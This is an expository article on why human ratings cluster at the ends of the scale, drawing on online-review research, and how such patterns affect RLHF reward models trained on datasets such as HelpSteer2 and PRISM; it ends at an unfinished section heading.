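# Polarized ratings and the learning of reward models from human scores

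## How human scores become a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgments of its responses. People read the model's responses to prompts and either score them or pick the better of two. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to these judgments so that it can give any response a number. Then they train the first model to write responses that get high numbers. The method became widely known with ChatGPT. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes it as now one of several stages in training a language model, the one that deals with style and with preferences that are hard to quantify.

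The method depends on human scores, which are known to cluster at the ends of the scale on many shopping and travel sites, with a large group at the top, a smaller one at the bottom and few in between. This is partly because of who chooses to leave a rating, and may also be partly because of the scale itself. If the scores used to train a reward model have the same pattern, it will carry over into the AI model's training.

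### One prompt and two responses

The running example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, is a question about who the South African president is. It comes from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models. Flan-T5-XXL gave only a name, Jacob Zuma. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and suggested checking a recent source. The person giving feedback preferred GPT-4's response.

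A developer needs many judgments like this one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI collected them for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write demonstrations of good answers, then fine-tuned a language model to imitate them. For each of about 33,000 prompts, the contractors then ranked four to nine responses. Each ranking implies a comparison between every pair of responses, so ranking nine responses yields 36 comparisons. The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

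People can also rate each response, for example from 1 for "very poor" to 5 for "excellent", or press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Lambert reports that developers commonly train on comparisons and keep ratings as side information. But some developers build comparisons from ratings by pairing the highest-rated response to a prompt with a lower-rated one, so flaws in the ratings can carry over into the comparisons.

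The reward model usually starts as a language model. The developer replaces the last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number for a prompt and response together. The developer then trains the new layer, and usually the rest of the model, so that the numbers fit the human judgments.

### Two standard fits

Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for a response and $r_\theta(x,y)$ for the number that the reward model gives, where $\theta$ stands for all its adjustable weights. With ratings, the usual fit is regression. If the dataset holds $n$ rated responses and $s_i$ is the rating of the $i$-th, the developer looks for the $\theta$ that makes the average squared error as small as possible:

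$$L_{\text{reg}}(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(r_\theta(x_i,y_i)-s_i\bigr)^2$$

Suppose somebody rates the Zuma response 1 and the Ramaphosa response 4, and the reward model currently gives them 2 and 3.5. The squared errors are 1 and 0.25, so training corrects the first prediction more strongly. When several people rate the same response, the reward that minimizes the total squared error is the mean of their ratings. Two 1s and two 5s therefore lead to the same reward as four 3s. Fitting the model this way also treats the category labels as quantities, so the steps from 1 to 2 and from 4 to 5 count as equal.

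With comparisons, the usual fit rests on the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the chance of preferring one response depend only on the difference between two rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\sigma\bigl(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\bigr),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The sign $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $\sigma$, the logistic function, turns any difference $z$ into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Now write $y_w$ for the response that the person preferred and $y_l$ for the other. The loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to what the person in fact chose:

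$$L_{\text{BT}}(\theta)=-\log\sigma\bigl(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\bigr)$$

If the reward model gives Ramaphosa a reward 2 higher than Zuma's, the loss is 0.13. If it gives Zuma the higher reward by the same amount, the loss is 2.13. The developer averages the loss over all comparisons and adjusts $\theta$ to reduce that average. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that this is logistic regression on reward differences, and cautions that the Bradley-Terry model is only a local approximation to a complex feedback process.

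The approximation leaves out the reason for disagreement. If 73 in 100 people prefer the second response, the best-fitting reward difference is about 1, whether all 100 are torn and lean slightly toward that response or 73 are certain it is better and 27 are certain it is worse.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes training on ratings and training on comparisons as the two popular ways to train a reward model, and collects both kinds of data for the same responses to compare them. The two methods are also mathematically linked. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) proves that if a model's squared error on single responses is small, its error in predicting preferences is also small. But the proof measures both errors against a true score. If people's ratings are used instead, the guarantee covers only agreement with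 those ratings.

### What comparisons leave open

Comparisons identify only differences in reward, and only between responses to the same prompt. Add 10 to the reward of every response about the South African president: each difference stays what it was, and so does the loss. The amount added can be another one for every prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call two reward functions $r$ and $r'$ equivalent when

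$$r(x,y)-r'(x,y)=f(x)$$

for some function $f$ of the prompt alone, and note that equivalent rewards imply the same preferences. So if one response gets a reward of 4 and a response to some other prompt gets 1, nothing in the comparisons says that the first is better. *ResponseRank* (2025) makes a related point about coverage, that rewards are comparable only where similar training comparisons connect the items. A dataset that only ever sets poems against poems leaves open how a poem stands against anything else.

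In practice, developers set the reward's level by convention. OpenAI shifted InstructGPT's reward so that the contractors' demonstrations scored zero on average. Regression on ratings does fix a level, because it treats a 4 as the same score on every prompt. That is useful to the extent that a 4 means the same thing on every prompt and from every person.

### Training on the reward

In the last step the developer has the AI model write responses to a fresh supply of prompts and adjusts it to raise this quantity:

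$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[r_\theta(x,y)\bigr]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\bigr)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, represented by the probability it gives each possible response, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and responses. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this step. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Without the penalty, the model can drift toward strange responses that score well because of errors in the reward model.

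In the best possible solution, which Rafailov and colleagues build on, the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times $e^{r/\beta}$. A constant added to all rewards for one prompt cancels out, so it doesn't matter that comparisons leave this constant undetermined. The size of the differences does matter, and a reward that ranks two responses correctly but exaggerates the gap between them still changes what the model does. Suppose the old model was equally likely to write either response about the president, the reward difference is 2 and $\beta$ is 1. The trained model should then favor the better response by $e^2$, or about 7 to 1. With a difference of 4, the ratio is about 55 to 1.

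Rafailov and colleagues use the same formula in direct preference optimization, which trains the AI model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The method still assumes the Bradley-Terry model, so distorted comparisons affect it too.

### From an opinion to a score

The discussion so far starts with a score already in the dataset. A simple model of how the score got there makes it easier to identify what can go wrong before that point.

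Person $j$ reads response $i$ and finds it good to some degree. That degree is the latent value $v_{ij}$, a point on a continuous line that nobody else can observe. The person then gives feedback, or doesn't. The chance of giving it is the feedback probability $p(v_{ij})$, which may depend on the latent value. A person who does give feedback places the response on the scale at

$$u_{ij}=b_j+a_j v_{ij}$$

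where $b_j$ is a personal offset, high for generous people and low for severe ones, and $a_j$, a positive number, is a personal stretch, large for people who spread their ratings widely. Last, the scale forces a choice. A five-point scale has four thresholds, $\tau_1<\tau_2<\tau_3<\tau_4$, and the person reports category $k$ when

$$\tau_{k-1}<u_{ij}\le\tau_k$$

with $\tau_0=-\infty$ and $\tau_5=+\infty$, so that the end categories take in everything beyond the outer thresholds.

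Statisticians have used these parts for a long time. *Bayesian Nonparametric Models for Multiple Raters* (2024) uses the same line cut by thresholds and interprets the hidden value as the rating before it was coarsened. *Applying Bayesian Hierarchical Probit Model to Interview Grade Evaluation* (2020) illustrates the offset with interviewers who grade candidates from 1 to 4. Two interviewers may have almost identical opinions of a candidate, but the generous one gives a 3 where the other gives a 2. *Tree-Structured Scale Effects in Binary and Ordinal Regression* (2019) allows the spread on the hidden line to differ between groups of people. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) uses a richer model that estimates a separate set of category steps for each rater, whereas the simple model above keeps one set of thresholds for everybody and puts all personal differences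 into $a_j$ and $b_j$.

The feedback probability $p$ differs a lot between settings. InstructGPT's contractors gave solicited feedback. They could skip a prompt when the task was very unclear but otherwise judged what OpenAI assigned to them, so their $p$ was presumably near 1. A thumbs-up button under a chatbot's response collects volunteered feedback, for which $p$ can be small and can vary with how the person feels.

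### Three routes to the same histogram

Two measures describe where ratings concentrate. Polarity is the share of ratings at the two ends of the scale. On a five-point scale, these are the 1s and 5s, and an even spread gives a polarity of 40%. Positive imbalance is the share of positive ratings among all positive and negative ratings. On a five-point scale, 4s and 5s are positive, 1s and 2s are negative, and 3s are not counted.

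A hypothetical response has 100 ratings: 18 ones, 8 twos, 12 threes, 20 fours and 42 fives. Its polarity is (18 + 42)/100, or 60%. It has 62 positive and 26 negative ratings, so its positive imbalance is 62/88, or 70%.

In the model, the share of ratings in category $k$ is

$$h_k=\frac{\int_{v\in k}p(v)\,f(v)\,dv}{\int p(v)\,f(v)\,dv}$$

where $f$ is the distribution of latent values among everyone who saw the response, and "$v\in k$" means the values that end up in category $k$ (leaving personal differences aside for a moment). The top line counts the people in that category, weighted by their chance of giving feedback, and the bottom line does the same for all categories together. Heavy ends can come from $p$, from where the categories begin and end, or from $f$.

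If they come from $p$, the cause is selection. The table shows 1,000 people who saw the response, sorted by the rating each would give if asked.

| Category | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who saw the response | 60 | 160 | 240 | 400 | 140 | 1,000 |
| Feedback probability | 30% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 30% | 10% |
| Ratings received | 18 | 8 | 12 | 20 | 42 | 100 |

The most common opinion is a 4, and polarity among all 1,000 people is only 20%. It triples among those who give a rating, because people with extreme opinions are six times as likely to give one. Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl call this tendency polarity self-selection in *The Extreme Distribution of Online Reviews* (2018). Positive imbalance barely changes, from 71% to 70%, because the probability of giving a rating rises equally at both ends of the scale.

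The category boundaries can produce the same histogram without any selection. If everyone gives a rating and latent values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, thresholds at −0.92, −0.64, −0.31 and 0.20 reproduce the histogram because they squeeze the three middle categories into a narrow band. This is a scale effect, a feature of the ratings that comes from the scale or from how people use it. Personal stretch can also produce a scale effect. With evenly spaced thresholds at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, the same distribution has a polarity of 13%, but if everyone stretches by a factor of 3, polarity rises to 62%.

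Scores may also pile up at both ends because opinions really are divided. Some users who ask about a president may want just the name and find GPT-4's caveats irritating, while others value them. In that case $f$ itself has two peaks, and the scores accurately reflect what people think.

Nobody can tell these cases apart using only the histogram, and more ratings of the same kind don't help. Any smooth bell curve of opinion can produce any histogram without empty categories, given the right thresholds. Any other distribution of opinion can too, given the right feedback probabilities, as long as every category has some people in it. Separating the causes takes other information, such as how many people saw the response and stayed silent, or several ratings by the same person. Brandes, Godes and Mayzlin (2019) faced this problem with hotel reviews in *What Drives Extremity Bias in Online Reviews?*.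 Truly extreme stays, a stronger urge to post about them, and the dropping out of guests with moderate stays could each explain the same shape, so they ran an experiment with the timing of reminder emails to distinguish these explanations.

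## Why online ratings pile up at the extremes

Online ratings cluster at both ends of the scale, usually with many more at the top, so a histogram of them tends to look like the letter J. Hu, Pavlou and Zhang (2007), in *Why do Online Product Reviews have a J-shaped Distribution?*, found this shape almost everywhere on Amazon. They collected about 4.25 million reviews of books, DVDs and videos, and in each category more than 70% of the reviews gave four or five stars. Pooling very good products with very bad ones could produce this shape, so they also tested products one at a time, leaving out any with fewer than 20 reviews, and rejected the hypothesis of a single peak for 90% of them. Products that averaged three stars mostly had two peaks as well, so a middling average usually meant that some buyers loved the product and others hated it.

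The pattern extends beyond Amazon. Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl (2020), in *The polarity of online reviews*, the journal version of their 2018 study, examined more than 280 million reviews from 25 platforms, including Yelp and Expedia, and found that most platforms combine high polarity with high positive imbalance. Brandes and colleagues surveyed earlier studies and found that about two thirds of ratings were extreme on sites where buyers and sellers don't rate each other. The top score alone made up 50% to 60%.

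High polarity and high positive imbalance often occur together, but they can have different causes. Much of the positive imbalance seems to arise when people decide what to buy, before anyone writes a review.

### What people choose to buy

Hu and colleagues gave 66 students a randomly selected music CD, *Mr. A-Z*, and asked them to listen to it and review it on a website built to look like Amazon's. Sixty of them did. The CD already had ratings on Amazon.

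| | Students asked to review | Amazon reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| One star | 7% | 17% |
| Five stars | 3% | almost half |
| Polarity | 10% | over 60% |
| Mean rating | 3.12 | 3.54 |

The students' ratings had a single peak in the middle. Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to two biases. Purchasing bias arises because people buy what they expect to like, so many who would have given a product a low rating never buy it. This raises the mean and the positive imbalance. Under-reporting bias, another name for polarity self-selection, arises after the purchase because buyers who loved or hated the product want to "brag or moan" about it, while those who found it all right don't bother to rate it.

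Purchasing bias alone should make one-star ratings rarer on Amazon than among the students. They were more than twice as common there, which fits the idea that buyers with moderate opinions stay silent. But the experiment can't show how large each bias is, because the students had chosen neither to own the CD nor to review it. The experiment was also small, since 3% and 7% of 60 reviews are about two and four people. And the students' opinions may have been milder than buyers' opinions, because somebody who gets a CD from a researcher may not care enough to love or hate it.

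*Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (2012) describes a study of Yahoo's music service that is more informative about the choice of what to rate. Users rated ten songs drawn at random from a pool of 1,000, and the study compared these ratings with those the same users had earlier chosen to give songs in the pool. Low ratings were far more common for the random songs. The people and the five-point scale were the same in both cases, so neither can explain the difference. The comparison doesn't show whether users had avoided the songs they disliked, or had heard them and not rated them.

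For books, purchasing bias seems to be strongest just after publication, when many of the buyers are fans of the author. Li and Hitt (2007), in *Self Selection and Information Role of Online Product Reviews*, followed the running average of the ratings of 2,203 hardback books on Amazon. With $T$ for the number of weeks since publication, the curve that fitted best was approximately

$$\text{average rating}=3.89+0.42\,e^{-0.156\,T}$$

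The average rating started at about 4.3 stars, and half of the early excess was gone after four and a half weeks. The average fell over time for 71% of the books, rose for 18% and had no clear trend for the rest. It was more likely to fall if the author had already published many books, as one would expect if fans buy first. Early praise from the author's friends could produce the same decline, but the result hardly changed when Li and Hitt repeated the analysis without the first five reviews.

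### Who leaves a review

Purchasing bias can explain why ratings lean positive, but not why so few are in the middle. Most researchers attribute the latter to polarity self-selection, which can be tested. A person who reviews everything isn't choosing what to review, so if selection matters, polarity should be lower where people review more often.

Schoenmueller and colleagues found that ratings were less polarized on platforms where each reviewer wrote more reviews. The number of reviews per reviewer explained 39% of the variance in polarity across platforms. This comparison is only suggestive, because platforms also differ in what they sell and how they ask for reviews. A comparison within Yelp removes many of those differences. For the same restaurants, 56.5% of ratings from infrequent reviewers were extreme, compared with 36.1% from frequent reviewers. If ratings were spread evenly across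 the five stars, 40% would be extreme, so by that standard the frequent reviewers' ratings were not polarized.

People who review a lot may also judge differently. Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, in *Reviewing Experts’ Restraint from Extremes and Its Impact on Service Providers* (2021), argue that practice makes reviewers consider more aspects of a hotel or restaurant, such as price, location and service, which makes their overall ratings less extreme. For example, suppose that each aspect has a 30% chance of being excellent, independently of the others. Someone who considers only the food would find 30% of restaurants excellent, while someone who requires excellence in four aspects would find fewer than 1% excellent.

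Nguyen and colleagues found that experienced reviewers gave fewer extreme ratings than novices on TripAdvisor, Yelp and the Chinese travel site Qunar. Individual reviewers also gave fewer extreme ratings as they gained experience, and two experiments supported experience as the explanation. Experienced reviewers were harsher than novices on places that averaged more than four stars, and kinder on places that averaged 3.5 or less. So the 20-percentage-point gap on Yelp probably reflects both selection and experience.

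Schoenmueller and colleagues randomly assigned people to review either the last restaurant they had been to or the one they would be most likely to review. They also ran this experiment with books. Reviews were less extreme when people had to review their most recent restaurant or book. Because the assignment was random, differences in experience can't account for the result, and neither can the rating scale.

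These participants were imagining which review they would write. *Online Review Solicitations Reduce Extremity Bias in Online Review Distributions* (Karaman, 2021) used data on real customers, including those who posted no review. A hotel group sent its guests a private satisfaction survey with a scale from 1 to 10, and guests could also post a public review on the group's website. Karaman could therefore see how satisfied the guests were whether or not they posted. The main analysis covers 389,789 survey takers. The hotel group randomly chose about a quarter of them and invited them to post a review.

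Among guests who were not invited to post a review, those who had privately given a rating of 4 or lower made up 5% of survey takers but 10% of those who posted, so they were twice as likely to post as the average guest. Very satisfied guests were also more likely to post than those with moderate experiences, but the difference was smaller. An invitation made all guests more likely to post, especially those with moderate experiences, so the reviews it brought in were more representative. Guests who had privately given a 10 were still overrepresented, making up 35% of those invited but 43% of the invited guests who posted.

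This is probably the most direct evidence for polarity self-selection in online reviews, because it compares people who post with people who don't on the same private scale. But only about 2% of the guests who received the survey completed it, and the analysis covers only members of the group's loyalty program, so the private ratings may also reflect some selection.

They also show that the positive lean doesn't depend on who decides to post. Most survey takers were satisfied, and public reviews overstated the average private rating to the same degree with and without invitations. Likewise, the people whom Schoenmueller and colleagues assigned to review their last restaurant or book still leaned positive. One explanation is again purchasing bias, since these people had chosen the hotel, restaurant or book themselves. The students who got the CD hadn't chosen it, and they gave about as many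 positive ratings as negative ones. It's also possible that most hotels and restaurants are good enough to satisfy most of their customers. A survey of every customer would remove polarity self-selection, but it would still leave out people who stayed away.

### Why moderate experiences go unreported

The usual explanation for the silence of moderate customers is that they get less out of writing a review. Brandes and colleagues propose another one, which is that they forget, or that the review drops off their list of things to do. In their model, a customer who hasn't posted yet does so each day with probability $r$. If the customer doesn't post, there is a probability $\phi$ that they drop out, and they then stay out unless a reminder brings them back. Without a reminder, the share of customers who ever post is

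$$\frac{r}{1-(1-r)(1-\phi)}$$

Suppose everyone has a 1% chance of posting on a given day, but each day 5% of the customers with a moderate experience drop out, compared with only 1% of those with an extreme one. In the end, about 17% of the first group and about 50% of the second will post. Customers with an extreme experience are then about three times as likely to post, even though nobody is more eager to post than anyone else.

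The two explanations predict different effects of a reminder email. If moderate customers drop out sooner, a reminder mostly brings back moderate customers and the share of extreme reviews should fall. It should not fall if people with extreme experiences are just more eager to post, or if there are simply more of them. (For eagerness, this requires that the daily chance of posting is low. In the experiment it was under 1% before any reminder.)

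Brandes and colleagues tested this with a European travel site in the summer of 2017. They randomly assigned customers to get their first reminder one, two, five or nine days after a hotel trip. The data covered 189,842 bookings and 35,238 reviews. On the first day after the trip, 55% of reviews from customers who had received the reminder were extreme, compared with 61% from customers who hadn't received it yet. Later comparisons, each between reviews written the same number of days after travel, gave similar results.

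The site used a six-point scale on which the lowest rating was very rare, so the researchers counted 1, 2, 3 and 6 as extreme, which is an unusual definition. The result held when they left out the 3s or added the 4s. A larger problem for the interpretation is that the email linked to the review form, so it may have worked partly by saving people effort and not only by reminding them. The drop from 61% to 55% is also modest, so most of the pattern remained after the reminder.

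Motivation probably matters as well. Brandes and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on Airbnb in which reminders with a $25 coupon led to less extreme reviews than reminders without one. A coupon gives people with moderate experiences a reason to write. Both explanations can be true, and how much each contributes likely differs between platforms.

### Fake reviews and inflated ratings

Fake reviews add to both peaks, because a seller who pays for praise wants five stars and one who wants to hurt a competitor gives one star. According to Brandes and colleagues, the 2018 version of the study by Schoenmueller and colleagues found some support for this explanation but a much smaller effect than that of selection. The hotel group Karaman studied accepted a review only with a reservation code, a name and the dates of the stay. Guests with extreme experiences were still overrepresented, so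 the pattern can arise without fake reviews. A business can also distort its ratings by inviting reviews only from customers it expects to be happy. Karaman mentions press reports that hotels did this with TripAdvisor's invitation service.

Honest customers may also give scores they don't believe in when they rate other people. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) studied a large online labor market where employers rate freelancers after each job. The average rating rose from 3.74 in early 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of perfect scores rose from 33% to 85%. Ratings also rose in four other online marketplaces.

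To test whether ratings had risen because freelancers had improved, Filippas and colleagues looked at other measures of employer satisfaction. For a time, the platform also asked employers for feedback that freelancers would not see. Average scores in this private feedback fell while public scores for the same jobs rose. Of the employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire the freelancer again, 28.4% gave four or more stars in public. Hardly any employers gave good private feedback and a low public rating.

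The written comments changed much less than the stars. Filippas and colleagues trained a model on early comments to predict the rating from the text, then applied it to later comments. Judging by the text, satisfaction improved somewhat, but more than half of the rise in ratings over six years was inflation. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 stars in 2015.

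One explanation for high ratings on freelancing platforms is that employers are reluctant to give bad ones, because the freelancer may complain or because they don't want to harm somebody's career. Once most ratings are high, a four-star rating does more damage than it used to, so employers become reluctant to give even that. This raises the average further, and the process continues.

After collecting private feedback for ten months, the platform began to publish average private scores on freelancers' profiles. It combined scores from several employers so that a freelancer usually couldn't tell who had given which one. The scores began to rise immediately, while the tone of the written comments changed little. Reluctance to harm freelancers explains this better than fear of retaliation, since employers remained nearly anonymous.

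Reputation inflation is a scale effect in the sense used here, because people's opinions stay roughly the same while the thresholds between the categories move down. Self-selection is an unlikely cause, since about 82% of employers left feedback. Reputation inflation fills the top category and empties the bottom one, so it produces a different histogram from the J on Amazon. Ratings on Airbnb, where hosts and guests rate each other, are also extreme almost only at the positive end. Polarity alone would not distinguish this pattern from the J, because it is high in both.

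### How much is due to the scale?

Reputation inflation shows that the way people use a scale can produce extreme ratings, but it is less clear whether a short scale does so by itself. According to Brandes and colleagues, Schoenmueller and colleagues found in the 2018 version of their study that extreme distributions were common on all 12 platforms with five-point scales. They were much rarer on platforms with longer scales, such as RateBeer, a beer-rating site with a 20-point scale, and MovieLens, a film recommendation site with a 10-point scale.

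Longer scales may show lower polarity partly because of arithmetic. If ratings were spread evenly, the two endpoints would hold 40% of them on a five-point scale, 20% on a ten-point scale and 10% on a 20-point scale. A longer scale therefore tends to lower polarity even if nobody's opinion changes, so a fair comparison has to count the same fraction of each scale as extreme.

The platforms also differ in more than scale length. RateBeer users are often enthusiasts who rate one beer after another. MovieLens users rate many films to get better recommendations, which gives them a reason to report that a film was just okay. Polarity self-selection would predict frequent rating on a platform with few extreme ratings, so the data fit both self-selection and scale length as explanations.

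Netflix ratings are also not polarized, although they came from a five-star scale, so a five-point scale doesn't have to produce a J-shaped distribution. Netflix users had a similar reason to rate many films as MovieLens users, which suggests that rating habits matter more than the number of categories. But Netflix is only one platform with one kind of product. To isolate the effect of scale length, a platform would have to assign different scales to its users at random.

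How guests use the scale can also reduce polarity. In Karaman's study, guests who posted without an invitation had to pass through a page showing the hotel's existing average, and many changed their score. Of those who had privately given 2 out of 10, which corresponds to one star, only 60% posted one star and the rest posted higher. Among invited guests, who did not see the average while posting, 96% stayed at one star. Part of this difference may be due to time, because uninvited guests often posted on a later day, but the difference was nearly as large among those who posted on the day of the survey. Karaman interprets it as conformity, without which the volunteered reviews would have been even more extreme.

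The evidence for selection includes several randomized experiments and one dataset with the opinions of people who stayed silent, so it is better than the evidence on scale length, which comes from comparing platforms that differ in many ways. Evidence for reputation inflation is also strong, but it concerns ratings that can harm a person's livelihood. Filippas and colleagues expect less inflation where people rate products on Amazon or restaurants on Yelp.

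The J-shaped distribution is not a fixed property of ratings, and scores can shift for reasons that have little to do with the product. *The Weekend Effect in Online Reviews* (Bayerl, Schoenmueller and colleagues, 2025) looked at 400 million reviews from 33 platforms and found that people give lower ratings on weekends.

### What the average loses

Many people who read reviews look only at the average, and selection can distort it even when both extremes are equally overrepresented. In the earlier example of 1,000 people who saw a response, their average opinion is 3.40, but the average of the 100 ratings is 3.60. The second average is higher because more of the 1,000 people were at the top of the scale than at the bottom. Hu and colleagues show more generally that the average equals a product's true quality only if the effects of the missing buyers and the missing reviewers happen to cancel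 out.

The distortion matters for sales forecasts. Hu and colleagues predicted Amazon sales better when they combined a product's average rating with its price, the spread of its ratings and the positions of the two peaks. Schoenmueller and colleagues surveyed people who rated songs they had not picked for review, and the survey averages tracked the songs' sales better than the Amazon averages did. In its summary of their research, Columbia Business School passes on the advice that shoppers should pay more attention to the number of reviews than to the score.

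Shoppers seem to correct for the biases only partly. Li and Hitt found that the average rating of 427 books in their sample, about a fifth, fell below its long-run level before recovering. This dip typically lasted from the 6th to the 19th week, when the average was about 0.16 stars too low. They attribute it to readers who bought the book because of the fans' early praise and were disappointed. If readers had discounted the praise, the average would have declined to its long-run level without falling below it.

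Very skewed ratings can still contain a lot of information. In *Learning from Online Ratings*, Hui, Klein and Stahl (2023) fitted a model of rating behavior to data from eBay, where the median seller has 100% positive feedback. In their model, 25 transactions are enough to identify a seller's type correctly more than 95% of the time.

Rare negative ratings can distinguish good sellers from bad ones even when both have high averages. Suppose good sellers get a negative rating in 1% of transactions and bad sellers in 10%. Their averages are 99% and 90% positive, which may both look excellent to a buyer. But after 25 rated transactions, a good seller has a 78% chance of having no negative ratings, while a bad seller has only a 7% chance. This works only if unhappy buyers keep reporting. If a bad seller's buyers report only one in ten bad transactions, that seller's negative rate drops to 1%,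 the same as a good seller's.

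## What scores collected for training AI models look like

The best-documented human scores for training reward models come from paid raters, who have to score middling responses too. If polarity self-selection is the main cause of the J-shaped distribution, these scores should be less polarized than Amazon reviews. They may still lean positive, because the responses usually come from models that are already fairly good.

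Published datasets mostly fit this prediction. Solicited scores nearly always lean positive and usually include more mid-scale ratings than online reviews do. But some datasets are as polarized as online reviews, so self-selection can't be the only cause of polarization.

### HelpSteer and HelpSteer2

The chip company NVIDIA has released several datasets of human scores. *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes the first. About 200 contractors scored 37,120 responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A single model wrote all the responses, and the contractors scored each one on its own.

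*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a second dataset of 21,362 responses, two for each prompt. The responses came from several generations of NVIDIA's models, another company's model and human writers. At least three people scored each response, and each person scored both responses to a prompt, one after the other.

The summary statistics for both datasets are means and standard deviations, without counts for each category. But these are enough to put limits on polarity. For a whole-number score $x$ from 0 to 4, the product $x(4-x)$ is 0 at both ends, 3 for a score of 1 or 3, and 4 for a score of 2. If the scores have mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the average of this product is

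$$A=m(4-m)-s^2$$

Only scores in the middle three categories add to this average, and each adds 3 or 4. The share of scores in the middle must therefore be between $A/4$ and $A/3$, so

$$1-\frac{A}{3}\;\le\;\text{polarity}\;\le\;1-\frac{A}{4}$$

For helpfulness in HelpSteer2, $A$ is 1.64, which puts polarity between 45% and 59%. Similar calculations give limits for positive imbalance and for the share of scores at the maximum.

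| | HelpSteer (2023) | HelpSteer2 (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, mean (standard deviation) | 2.79 (0.98) | 2.87 (1.27) |
| Helpfulness, polarity | 19–39% | 45–59% |
| Helpfulness, positive imbalance | 80–100% | 71–87% |
| Coherence, mean (standard deviation) | 3.30 (0.77) | 3.64 (0.65) |
| Coherence, share at the maximum | 39–49% | 69–73% |

HelpSteer fits the prediction well. Its helpfulness scores lean strongly positive, but their polarity is below the 40% that an even spread would give. In HelpSteer2, polarity is above 40% and may be as high as the 56.5% found among Yelp's infrequent reviewers. At least 31% of HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores are 4s and at most 15% are 0s, so they lean toward the top of the scale, as Amazon's ratings do.

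Since HelpSteer2's raters didn't choose what to score, the increase in polarity must have other causes. One is probably that the responses themselves differed more in quality. NVIDIA's models in HelpSteer2 ranged from 8 billion to 340 billion parameters, whereas HelpSteer used one model with 43 billion.

Another possible cause is that raters scored the two responses to a prompt in sequence. Wang and colleagues chose this procedure so that a much better response would get a much higher score. The procedure may also have led raters to exaggerate small differences, which would be a scale effect.

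*Poolwise* (2026) reports that differences between prompts account for 24% of the variance in helpfulness scores in HelpSteer, so responses to the same prompt tend to get similar scores. In HelpSteer2, differences between prompts account for only 2%, and the scores of two responses to the same prompt have a correlation of −0.08. One would normally expect a positive correlation, since a hard prompt should lower both scores.

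This would happen if raters pushed the two scores apart. But the two responses always came from different sources, so a strong model's response was more likely to be paired with a weaker one, which also lowers the correlation. Filtering had also excluded about half of all annotations. If raters did push the scores apart, a HelpSteer2 score partly reflects how a response compares with the one next to it, so a 4 on one prompt may not mean the same as a 4 on another.

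Even with this wider spread, many pairs of responses are tied. Wang and colleagues turned the HelpSteer2 training data into comparisons by preferring the response with the higher helpfulness score. They discarded about 29% of the pairs because both responses had the same score.

### Ratings on a hidden slider

PRISM, the dataset with the question about the South African president, used a much finer scale. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries in late 2023 to talk with 21 language models. They wrote their own prompts and rated every response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The slider recorded a number from 1 to 100 but did not display it.

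The 68,371 ratings have a mean of 65.1 and a standard deviation of 29.3. An even spread from 1 to 100 would have a mean of 50.5 and a standard deviation of 28.9. If participants had given only 1s and 100s, with the same mean of 65.1, the standard deviation would have been about 47. So the ratings lean positive but are much less polarized than they could be.

The histogram is smooth except for spikes at 1, 50 and 100. Kirk and colleagues don't give the size of the spikes, but it can be calculated from the public data. Some bunching at 1 and 100 is expected, because a person who finds one response excellent and the next even better can't go past the end of the slider. The spike at 50 occurs because the slider started there and some participants didn't move it. A rating of 50 can therefore mean that the response was average or that the participant didn't rate it.

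PRISM also has a form of purchasing bias. Participants first saw responses from up to four models, then continued the conversation with whichever model they had rated highest. Ratings in later turns were higher on average and closer together. More than half of all the ratings come from these later turns, so the overall mean partly reflects people rating a model they had already chosen. Ratings from the first turn alone are therefore the ones to use for measuring what participants thought of the models in general. In the first turn, most participants centered their ratings near the middle of the slider or slightly above it, and used more than half of its length.

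Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, invited back 530 of the participants in 2025 to rate whole conversations with four newer models. The slider had the same labels at its ends. Conversations without technical errors averaged about 60, so the ratings again leaned positive without clustering near the top.

PRISM-X also found that differences between raters accounted for about 23% of the variance in ratings that remained after adjustment for the model, the type of conversation and technical errors. Raters' personal averages had a standard deviation of about 12 points, so a rater one standard deviation above the mean would give about 24 points more than a rater one below it. This gap may partly reflect the quality of the responses as well as the raters' generosity, because each person had their own conversations.

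### When raters differ on the same responses

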